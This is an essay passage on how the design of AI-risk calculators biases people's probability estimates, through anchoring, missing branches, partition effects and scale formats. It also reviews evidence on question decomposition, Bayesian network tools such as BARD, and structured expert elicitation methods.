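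The preset worldviews in the AI Safety Camp map link starting values to well-known people. The builders mention Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate is at the other extreme. Two users who each start by editing a different one of these presets could reach very different estimates.

Users can be right to move towards an expert's number, because the expert may know something they don't. But a preset needs a number for every box, including the chance that a single dangerous AI has an internal model of the danger. The expert may never have thought about that question, and then the user is deferring to a language model's guess. Presets could also distort the crux analysis, because two opponents who edit the same preset will end up with similar numbers in the boxes they barely touched, and the map will count those as points of agreement.

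No published study appears to have measured anchoring in an AI-risk calculator. The closest thing to evidence is one participant's suspicion about the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to estimate the risk of various catastrophes. The participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, later wrote that many others may have anchored on the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith. The question's documentation mentioned both figures, and the participant thought people took them as the "doomer" position and didn't want to sound crazier than that.

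This is one person's impression of what other people were thinking, and it describes a social worry at least as much as anchoring. The final medians for AI extinction by 2100 were 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, so access to the same documentation didn't lead the groups to agree. However, the experts might have given higher numbers without the documentation, and finding out would require a comparison group.

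Researchers could run a cheap randomized test by assigning volunteers to four versions of the same calculator, with identical wording but different starting values. One version would start with Carlsmith's values, which multiply to 5.1%, one with Soares's (69%), one with 50% for every premise (1.6%), and one with no values. Researchers could then apply the measure from the wheel experiment to each slider separately. On premise 5, Carlsmith's value is 40% and Soares's is 95%. If those two groups finished with medians of 50% and 61%, the pull would be 20%, because the medians would differ by 11 points and the starting values by 55.

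A fifth group could see Soares's numbers labeled as picked at random by a computer. If that group's estimates moved much less than those of the group that saw the numbers as an expert's view, most of the effect would be deference to Soares. The researchers should also ask everyone for a direct estimate a week later, without the calculator, to see whether the starting values had changed what people believe or only what they entered.

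### Missing branches

The builder of a model influences its answer by deciding which branches to list, even before choosing any numbers. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to the last branch.

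Another group saw a tree that left out the starting system, ignition and vandalism, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Based on the first group's answers, that category should have risen to 46.8%, but the second group gave it 14%. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice how much was missing.

Carlsmith's "percentage point or two" for routes outside his six premises is a catch-all of this kind. The people with the shortened tree gave their catch-all about 30% of the share it should have had. If Carlsmith underrated his as badly, he should have added between three and seven points, which could more than double his original 5%. His error is probably smaller because he had thought through several of those routes individually, but that reason doesn't apply to a user who has only read six short questions.

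The endings of the AI Safety Camp map cover every possible world, so its omissions are questions missing inside the boxes. The commenters who complained about these omissions noticed them because they already had views on treaties, alignment research and the speed of progress. The fault-tree result suggests that most visitors wouldn't notice them.

### Splitting a branch

Fischhoff's team also found that people judged a branch more important when they saw it split into two. Adding detail to the whole tree had only small effects.

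Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, offers an explanation. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a degree of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support. Listing the parts of A usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities or makes them more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58%. Their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

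Suppose, using invented numbers, that "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "it doesn't" has a support of 4. The judged probability of catastrophe is 1 / 5, or 20%. If a tool replaces the first description with engineered pandemics, automated warfare and loss of control, its support might rise to 1.5, and the probability to 1.5 / 5.5, or 27%. If the tool also lists ways for things to go well, and this raises the support for the second description to 6, the probability returns to 20%. A tool that spells out one side and leaves the other as a single box will therefore tend to raise the probability of the detailed side.

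*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which each AI researcher received one of three versions of a question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for the version about future AI advances as the cause and 10% for the version about humans' inability to control advanced AI. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the second answer shouldn't be higher. Different people answered the two versions, which could explain some of the gap, but naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

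### Equal shares

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) found that people's probabilities were also biased towards an even spread over whatever events the analyst had listed. They call this partition dependence and suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little. This resembles anchoring, except that the starting number comes from counting the options.

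Suppose someone believes a scenario has a 10% chance, but their answer moves 30% of the way from that belief towards an equal split among the options. They would answer 22% if there are two options (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50%) and 13% if there are five (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%).

Wording alone can change the number of options people have in mind. Asking whether Sunday will be the hottest day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking which day will be hottest suggests seven. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found in 2003 that people's probability estimates leaned towards one half with the first wording and one seventh with the second. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supports the effect but finds that it depends on context more than expected.

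A scenario's position in a tree also affects its probability. The AI Safety Camp map reaches its five endings through two-way splits. With every split at 50%, the ending where AI doesn't add to the danger gets 50%, and the ending with several dangerous AIs gets 25%. The ending where a single AI expects the harm it is causing, which is the classic story of a misaligned superintelligence, gets 6.25%. It would get 20% on a flat list of five equally likely endings, and 50% if the builders had made it the first split.

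The draft tree from AI Safety Camp had a dozen boxes for an AI's abilities, ranging from reasoning ability to model optimization, but only two for its surroundings (favourable human policy and the continuing capacity to develop AI). Anyone could argue that both were already certain, which would have left users almost nothing to estimate about the outside world. The participant who later built the three-factor tool took on the branch on surroundings and began asking why the team was treating it as an afterthought.

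Whether such a tree makes AI look too dangerous or too safe depends on how its boxes combine. If danger requires all 12 capabilities and a user gives each a 90% chance, the chance of having them all is 28%. If each capability is a separate, independent route to danger with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 72%. In both cases, users give little attention to people or institutions that might stop a dangerous system, much as people using the shortened fault tree gave little attention to the ignition.

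### When the scale changes the answer

Changing the question's format produced the largest shift in extinction estimates. FRI surveyed 912 college graduates to compare their answers with those from its tournament. The graduates' median estimates by 2100 were 5% for human extinction and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' and experts' answers.

FRI then gave the same group a different form, which listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The AI estimate dropped by a factor of 600,000.

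Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discusses the result in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says many people don't distinguish between 2% and 1 in 300,000 when they want to call something unlikely. His example is Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI extinction and put its probability at about 15%.

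The second form changed both the scale and the examples, so we can't tell from the drop which mattered more. When FRI later removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may have used that number to mean "very unlikely". Either way, 1 in 30 million is no more trustworthy than 2%. At the time of the interview, FRI hadn't tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, who probably already had firmer opinions.

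A slider that moves in whole percentage points has the opposite problem, since it offers nothing between 0% and 1%. Answer categories may push estimates up too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard in which people chose a range for their probability of an AI catastrophe. The median answer fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% in the survey of AI researchers, who could enter any number. The format is only one possible reason for the difference, because people who attend an event on AI risk may be unusually worried.

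How a tool displays its result can also affect how users react to it. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally see a 5% risk as smaller than a risk of 1 in 20, and 1 in 20 as smaller than 10 in 200. So a user might accept a total of 5% but go back and lower some sliders after seeing the same total as 10 in 200. The paper recommends showing several formats together.

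### Reducing the influence of the design

A calculator can avoid the pull of starting values by leaving the inputs blank. When Liu and Conrad used sliders with no initial position, people didn't find the survey harder or less satisfying, but they skipped more questions on the 101-point scale. A calculator can address skipped questions by hiding the total until the user has answered everything. A 21-point scale, with steps of five percentage points, would also weaken the pull of a starting value, but Thorstad couldn't have entered his 0.1% or 0.5% on it.

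Replacing sliders with text boxes removes the handle that users can leave in place, but it may introduce other biases. According to a YouGov article comparing the two formats, earlier research found that people filling in a text box tend to think only of the low end of the scale and give more answers ending in 0 or 5.

Designers could easily ask users for their own estimates before showing them anyone else's. *Slider-scale Initiation Point, Post-stimulus* (Gosney, 2024) provides some evidence on what happens when people later see their own number again. Gosney asked 11,469 American adults how likely they were to shop with a brand and recommend it, then told them the brand would donate to charity and asked again. The second slider started at zero for half of them and at their first answer for the rest. The two groups' average second answers differed by less than one point out of 100, and starting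 from the earlier answer gave less noisy data.

That result supports letting people return to their own settings, at least for questions as familiar as shopping. It doesn't show that giving a first answer makes people less influenced by Carlsmith's numbers, since nobody in the experiment saw another person's answer. A user could also anchor on their first answer and adjust the stage probabilities until they multiply to it.

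Asking people for ranges instead of single numbers does not fix a badly chosen list of possibilities. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave lower and upper probabilities, and both still depended on how many possibilities the researchers had listed. Adding an "other" box helps less than one might hope, given how little probability people assigned to it in the car experiment. Naming the most likely of the missing routes would probably work better.

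A tool could also correct the lean towards equal shares by calculation. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats each judgment as a mixture of what the person believes and a tendency to spread probability evenly. If someone is known to move 20% of the way towards 50% on yes-or-no questions, a stated 26% becomes (26 − 0.2 × 50) / 0.8 = 20%. This shift is hard to estimate because a website would first need each visitor to answer several overlapping questions. The correction also might not carry over from one kind of question to another.

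Using several alternative trees would at least make the builder's influence visible. The person at the start of this section got 9.9% from the chain and 23.8% from the map, and they would know from the gap that at least one figure was wrong. The average of the two is 16.9%, close to the considered estimate of 16.4%, but only because the errors in this example run in opposite directions. If both trees omitted treaties, their results would agree but share the same error. It would be safer to have people with opposing views build the trees separately, then ask each user to fill in both in random order.

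## Does breaking up a question or drawing it as a network improve accuracy?

Even if people with opposing views built trees that gave the same answer, that answer could be wrong, and nobody can yet check an estimate of extinction risk against the outcome. But researchers have tested decomposition, which means splitting one hard judgment into smaller ones and combining them by calculation, on questions whose answers they could look up. The results vary enormously. In one 1994 experiment, decomposition made people's errors 50 times smaller on one problem and almost ten times larger on another.

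### How errors build up in a product

Suppose someone estimates k factors and multiplies them. A convenient measure of error is the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value, because it treats an estimate of double the true value and an estimate of half the true value as equally wrong. If each factor has a typical log-error of s, and the errors on any two factors have a correlation of r, the typical log-error of the product is

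s × √(k + k(k − 1)r)

A typical error here is one standard deviation, so about one estimate in three is off by more. With s = 0.5, each factor is typically wrong by a factor of 1.65. For six factors with unrelated errors, the formula gives 0.5 × √6 = 1.22, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of 3.4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 × √21 = 2.29, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 10.

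Decomposition beats a direct estimate when its typical error is smaller. The last column of this table shows how accurate each of six factors must be for the decomposition to match a direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of 3.

| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the product if each factor is off by a factor of 1.65 | Error allowed on each factor to match the direct estimate |
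| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (unrelated) | 3.4 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.27 |
| 1 (identical) | 20 | 1.20 |

So the person has to know the parts considerably better than the whole, and the advantage needed grows quickly when the errors are in the same direction. Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy in effect describes the bottom row, since he thinks people underestimate the probability of nearly every stage.

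The formula suits quantities and small probabilities better than large probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Of Carlsmith's six estimates, only the two at 40% could be off by a factor of 1.65 in either direction. His 95% for the last premise could be much too high but at most 5 percentage points too low.

### Quantities people could look up

Early results were encouraging. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked people questions such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans used in 1970. They suggested that accuracy may improve if a person supplies the data and a computer analyzes them, as with an AI-risk calculator.

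MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that decomposition helped only with very large, unfamiliar numbers, and first re-examined older data. On the three problems from 1975 with the largest and most uncertain answers, decomposition cut the typical error from a factor of 18 to 5.7. In a 1988 experiment by MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, it cut the error on six such problems from a factor of 99 to 3. But on five problems with smaller answers that people roughly agreed about, such as the number of physicians, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

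People have trouble with large numbers, and researchers do too. The 1975 paper misprinted the number of cards that listeners sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the error.

For their new experiment, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities directly or in parts. They scored each answer by its error ratio, which is calculated by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1.

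| Problem | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
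| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition helped on five of the six problems with large answers and hurt on three of the four with small answers. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the problems with large answers as about 20-fold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The gains for shoes and trousers were small enough to be due to chance.

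The immigrants problem is an example of how decomposition fails. People disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the answer, and their errors on the parts were related. The median estimate of one part, the US population, was off by a factor of 2, so most of the error must have come from the other parts. When people estimated the number of immigrants directly, they at least had a rough sense that it was in the thousands.

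Breaking questions into parts made people slightly less overconfident. They expected 33% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 9% were. People who answered directly expected 39% to be that close, and 11% were. The gap was 24 points instead of 28 because expectations fell by more than the success rate did.

A 1993 study by Stephen Hora and colleagues fits the pattern. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, decomposition was more accurate in that study for three quantities with at least eight digits, including the 1986 sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii.

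In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) found no benefit from breaking up a question. They asked people to estimate quantities from an almanac by giving five points on a probability distribution for each, such as a value they were 99% sure the true answer wouldn't exceed. One group estimated the quantities directly, another estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, and a third chose both the parts and how to combine them.

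Neither kind of decomposition significantly improved the accuracy of the middle estimates or the calibration of the distributions, but both changed the direction of the errors. People who estimated directly tended to guess too low, and many true answers were above their 99th percentiles. People who estimated in parts tended to guess too high, with many true answers below their 1st percentiles.

Participants in that study reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. The researchers also helped them by telling them the US population, which the Oregon group didn't have. So even if six narrow questions feel easier than one broad one, that is weak evidence that multiplying the six answers will give a more accurate estimate. People who chose their own parts did no better than those who used the researchers' parts, which is slight evidence against the idea that calculators would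 work better if users could build their own trees.

MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a check that would also suit AI risk. They suggest asking a small sample of people the question both directly and in parts, then comparing how widely the middle half of the answers spreads under each method. If the direct answers are closer together than the estimates recombined from the parts, they recommend using the direct answers. This checks for noise but not for bias, since a group can agree on a number that is far too low.

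They expect the same difficulty with very small numbers, such as the 1 in 100 million chance that an American will die of botulism next year, though they tested only large numbers. If they are right, decomposition should help most when someone can't tell whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. The college graduates whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million on a different form had this problem. Someone deciding between 10% and 30% is less likely to benefit.

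### Averaging probabilities is safer than multiplying them

The clearest success with probabilities comes from *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), in which Don Kleinmuntz, Michael Fennema and Mark Peecher gave graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions. In the decomposed version, students judged the probability of a related event, then the probability of the answer if that event was true and if it was false. For example, to judge whether Peru has more people than Australia, a student could first estimate the probability that Peru has more than 25 million people, then answer the original question assuming it does and assuming it doesn't. The researchers then used the law of total probability to average the two answers, weighting each by the probability of its assumption.

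The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones. They were also more consistent when students retook the questionnaire. That consistency would be useful for AI risk, where even Carlsmith's central estimate varied with his mood.

The researchers credit averaging, which cancels some of the random error in the separate judgments and makes answers less extreme. The second effect helps people who are too sure of themselves. A student who would have said 95% might give the related event a 70% chance, then answer 95% if it happened and 60% if it didn't, for a weighted average of 84.5%.

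Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer had worked out the theory in 1988. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, they derived an expression for the random error of a decomposed estimate from the properties of its parts. The simplest case has one related event:

P(A) = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Here w is the probability of the related event, and a and b are the probabilities of A with and without it. Suppose w is 50%, a is 70% and b is 50%, and every judgment, including a direct estimate of A, has a typical error of 10 percentage points. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 7.3 points if the errors are unrelated, and 8.9 points if the errors on a and b have a correlation of 0.5. If those two errors are identical, the typical error is 10.2 points, slightly worse than answering directly.

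The benefit also depends on how different the two cases are. With a at 95% and b at 5%, the error in w matters so much that the combined estimate is typically off by 11.4 points, even if the errors are unrelated. This is a problem for AI risk because people often want to split the question on something decisive. The earlier example, in which a user gave a 5% risk if alignment techniques succeed and 80% if they don't, is close to this case. Such a split may explain the person's view well without making the total less noisy.

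The difference between averaging and multiplying explains much of the conflict between the experiments. When factors are multiplied, a proportional error in any of them carries through to the answer, and the errors cancel only if some factors are too high and others too low. Averaging gives each judgment only part of the weight. The 1996 result therefore supports the AI Safety Camp map, which averages the risks in different worlds, more than it supports Carlsmith's chain. Its support even for the map is limited, because less extreme answers help on general-knowledge questions, where people are often overconfident, but hurt when the true probability is tiny.

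### Forecasts of real events

Most people who build AI-risk chains multiply the probabilities of events that either happen or don't. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* finds hardly any evidence that this improves forecasts. It relies on a 2006 review by Michael Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised by how seldom anyone had compared decomposed forecasts with a control group.

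The successes in that review mostly involve series of numbers, such as monthly sales. Forecasters did better when they estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random component separately, and when they judged the effects of several special events one at a time. Those tasks have little in common with multiplying six probabilities. According to the review, decomposition can also reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people out. Carlsmith's premise 5 is probably an unfamiliar part, since people have to imagine the aftermath of a disaster unlike any in history to judge it.

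The few results for compound events aren't encouraging either. When untrained forecasters directly estimated the probability of two events together, their estimates were as well calibrated as those researchers calculated from the forecasters' separate judgments.

The post proposes an experiment in which four forecasters divide 70 questions among themselves and spend 20 minutes on each, breaking up some at random and answering the others in their usual way. They could finish in under six hours, but the result would probably be inconclusive. If Brier scores vary by about 0.2 from question to question, comparing 35 forecasts of each kind would reliably detect only a difference of more than about 0.1, which is very large when answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Having different people use the two methods on the same question would remove some of that noise, because some questions are harder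 than others.

Forecasting tournaments provide indirect evidence. Chang, Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that Good Judgment Project volunteers who received less than an hour of training had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers. The project assigned the training at random, so the training probably caused the improvement. But the training covered several techniques, including finding comparable past cases and averaging several estimates, so the improvement can't be attributed to breaking up questions.

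Such tests are much easier to repeat with language models, since a researcher can ask the same model the same question under many different instructions. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts this way in 2025, and most made hardly any difference to forecasting accuracy. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, while telling models to reason in explicitly Bayesian steps made their forecasts noticeably worse. The main models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were far weaker than those available now, and a Bayesian prompt isn't the same as a chain of stages. Still, the result suggests that a procedure that is correct in theory can make forecasts worse when the forecaster has to invent the numbers for it.

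### A drug test, step by step

Networks have done better in experiments than simply multiplying estimates together. The most thorough tests used BARD (Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi), a system that helps groups without statistical training build Bayesian networks. In a Delphi procedure, people answer separately, see one another's anonymous work and revise their own.

*BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the system's training problems, in which the Olympics tests a swimmer called Sam for a banned drug. Past tests suggest that 4% of weightlifters take it, runners are half as likely to, and swimmers are half as likely as runners, which gives Sam a starting probability of 1%. The test wrongly flags 2% of clean athletes and misses 5% of cheats. Sam's first and second samples are both positive. The rules call for a ban only if the probability of cheating is at least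 98%.

The calculation is easier with 10,000 swimmers:

| Evidence | Cheats who fit it | Clean swimmers who fit it | Chance that Sam cheated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| First sample positive | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Both samples positive | 90 | 4 | 96% |

The figure after the first sample is much lower than many people would expect from a test that correctly clears 98% of clean swimmers. Clean swimmers are so common that their false positives outnumber the real cheats two to one. The second sample removes nearly all of those false positives.

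Sam's doctor then confirms that she was taking M879, a legal medicine that can trigger a positive result. In the researchers' network, the chance that she cheated drops from 96% to 49%. This is explaining away, as in the barn fire example, because the medicine is another possible cause of the positive results. The second sample also becomes much weaker evidence of cheating, since the medicine can affect both tests.

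A person solves the problem in BARD by building the network and entering the evidence one piece at a time. As long as the network includes the base rate and the rival cause, the software accounts for both without the person having to notice either.

Sam should escape the ban whatever the medicine does, since even two positive results leave the probability below 98%. The 49% is less secure because it depends on how often M879 triggers a positive test, which the problem doesn't specify, so someone had to choose a figure. Working backwards, and assuming that the medicine hardly affects the results of cheats, 49% implies that it raises a clean swimmer's chance of a positive result from 2% to nearly 10%.

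### Three trials of BARD

People need help with problems like this, and they often don't realize it. When Liefgreen and colleagues extended their coin puzzle to three coins and two light bulbs, only 4% to 8% of participants got both questions about the knock-on effects right, fewer than the 11% expected from guessing. In the plane-crash study by Pilditch and colleagues, people who saw conflicting reports did no better than chance but on average rated their confidence at 61 out of 100.

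Cruz, Desai and colleagues tested a version of BARD without the group features in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (2020). Over two days in a computer lab, 59 people worked on three long reasoning problems, with up to two and a half hours for each. The network software was used by 29 of them, and the other 30 wrote their answers in blank Word documents after general training in how to reason with probabilities. Independent markers gave points for correct answers and for explanations, such as noting that one source was more reliable than another.

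People who used the network software earned 48% of the points, and a comparison group without it earned 32%. That gap is 0.85 standard deviations of the comparison group's scores, so the average software user did better than about 80% of that group. On the questions that asked for a specific answer, software users earned 48% and the comparison group earned 20%, a gap of 1.62 standard deviations.

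Some of the difference may have come from practice, because the network users had three and a half hours of training and the others had one and a half. The researchers also assigned people to groups by the dates they signed up for, which isn't quite random. Still, an advantage this large is impressive for beginners using software that normally requires a several-day course.

*Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process*, by Bolger, Nyberg and colleagues, tested the Delphi part of the system separately. People with a little training drew network diagrams for two problems. Each person then saw six other diagrams for each problem, rated them and could revise their own. The participants thought these other diagrams came from the rest of their group, but the researchers had selected them in advance from earlier participants' work.

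The revised diagrams and the ones people rated highest were both 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations closer to the correct diagram than the first attempts. Choosing the best diagram worked better than revising one's own, and it seemed quicker. Participants picked their variables from a supplied list and didn't enter any probabilities, so they improved only at deciding which variables affect which others. For AI risk, nobody has a correct diagram to compare against.

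The full system was one of four that the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, funded under a program called CREATE. IARPA wanted software that would help analysts reason better, and set a target improvement of at least 0.25 standard deviations for the first phase and 1.0 for the last. An independent team tried to test all four systems with volunteers who received little compensation, but so many users of each system dropped out that the team stopped the trial without any useful data.

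The BARD researchers had anticipated this and ran a smaller trial with better pay, reported in *Individuals vs. BARD*. They randomly assigned 256 people either to use BARD in one of 25 teams or to work alone with Google's office software. The 58 people working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods that could, in principle, solve every problem exactly.

The trial used three problems over five weeks. The teams beat the individuals by 1.6 standard deviations on a problem about smoking and cancer, by 2.2 on one that involved explaining away, and by 1.4 on one with dependent evidence. All three gaps exceeded IARPA's target for the final phase, though that target was for harder problems.

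### What the trials leave open

The largest gaps arose because the teams' comparison group scored so low. The teams earned 41% of the points on average, less than the 48% earned by the solo network users in the earlier lab experiment. But their comparison group earned only 17%, compared with 32% for the lab's. The lab recruited from a university's pool of participants and offered bonuses of up to £250 for the best work, which may have made people try harder.

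Comparing teams with individuals also mixes the effect of the network with the effect of having more people. About five members of each team took part in a typical week. If five people each write a report, their scores follow a bell curve, and someone always picks the best report, it will score about 1.2 standard deviations above the average individual's on average, even without software. Real teams can't pick that reliably, and the lab experiment shows that the software helps people who work alone. But nobody tested teams using BARD against teams using Google Docs. The BARD researchers think it highly unlikely that ordinary teams would have won on these problems. They are probably right, but we still don't know how much of the gap would remain in that comparison.

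The report template may also have contributed to the advantage. BARD prompted people to include points that earned marks, and it generated text they could copy. In the lab experiment, the large gap on specific questions suggests that the templates weren't the main reason for the better scores. The researchers didn't report that breakdown for the full trial.

About half of the participants dropped out, a similar share in both groups. Scores are available for 44 individuals on the first problem but only 23 on the last, while 21 of the 25 teams stayed to the end. The people who stayed were probably more confident or more able, but this should have raised the individuals' average at least as much as the teams'. The markers could tell the two kinds of report apart, so the researchers disguised some reports as coming from the other group. This had no detectable effect on the marks.

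The researchers also expected the software to help more as the problems got more complicated. Its advantage grew a little in the second part of the explaining-away problem and not at all in the second part of the dependent-evidence problem. The trial therefore gives little reason to expect even larger benefits on a problem as complicated as AI risk. *BARD* (Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022), the final published description of the system, says that it helps "for suitable problems".

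A suitable problem in these trials had a known right answer and most or all of its probabilities in the text. Participants had to find those numbers, put them in the right places and let the software combine them. The trials are therefore good evidence for the first benefit a model might offer, which is combining one's beliefs correctly. They don't test whether people can supply good numbers, which the BARD researchers list first among the questions that need more research.

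Better ways of combining probabilities could still help people revise their AI-risk estimates, for example after a serious accident. But most visitors to an AI-risk site only want to turn their current beliefs into an overall probability, and multiplying six numbers is the easier part of that.

The example of Sam's medicine is closer to what those visitors face, because the strength of the medicine's effect isn't given in the text and has to be guessed. If M879 gives clean swimmers a 3% chance of a positive test, the probability that she cheated is 91%. If it gives them a 50% chance, the probability is 3.5%. The network and the arithmetic are the same in both cases. Every input in Carlsmith's chain is a guess of this kind.

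## What does formal expert elicitation do that a web calculator does not?

When every input is a guess, the result depends on who is guessing and how. Volcanologists, food-safety agencies and nuclear engineers have the same problem, and many of them use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' probability judgments. Most of the effort in formal elicitation goes into getting the numbers that visitors to a web calculator have to supply themselves.

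### Four procedures

BARD includes Delphi, a procedure the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. Experts give reasons with their answers, an organizer shares both without names, and then everyone answers again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) summarizes the principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a famous one and the famous one change their answer without embarrassment. After the last round, the organizer usually reports the average or the median.

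The Sheffield framework, SHELF, asks experts to agree on a probability curve instead of averaging their separate ones. The experts read a shared dossier of evidence and settle the exact definition of the quantity. Each then privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles, and a facilitator shows the group the resulting curves. They discuss why the curves differ, then choose one that a rational, impartial observer would accept after hearing the whole discussion. They can agree on this curve without giving up their own opinions.

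IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts study the question and answer privately, discuss one another's answers with a facilitator, and then answer privately again. The organizer averages the answers. For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to make them less overconfident than asking for a range at a set level, such as 90%.

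Organizers can also use the "investigate" step to fix bad questions. According to *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts on African wildlife attended an hour-long briefing before making any estimates, and their comments often led the organizers to redraw the groups of species. Experts at a similar meeting might have noticed the ambiguous "would" in Noetel's shortened version of Carlsmith's fourth premise.

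Roger Cooke's classical model, from the 1980s, adds a test of the experts. Besides the questions of interest, they answer seed questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who did well on the seed questions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a typical application, in which each expert gave price forecasts confidentially and only the analysts had the answers to the seed questions.

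### Scoring two experts

For each seed question, an expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These split the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. With N seed questions, the calibration score is

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here sᵢ is the share of true values that landed in bin i, pᵢ is the share expected from a perfectly calibrated expert, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

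An expert could score well by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also measures information:

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the whole plausible range that bin i covers. Someone who spreads probability evenly over the range scores zero, and narrower estimates score higher. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each with an answer between 0 and 100. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same three percentiles for every question.

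| | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentiles given (5th, median, 95th) | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True values in each of the four bins | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.116 |
| Weight | 57% | 43% |

B's 90% ranges contained only six of the ten true values, but they were a third as wide as A's, so B still gets considerable weight. If A now gives a 20% chance that some quantity will exceed a danger level and B gives 60%, the weighted average is 37%, compared with 40% under equal weights.

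Calibration scores fall steeply, though, as an expert's ranges miss more true values. If B's ranges had contained only four true values, two in each middle bin, B's calibration score would be 0.002, B's weight would be about 1%, and the combined answer would be 20.5%. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score and ignore experts who score below it.

### Do the procedures work?

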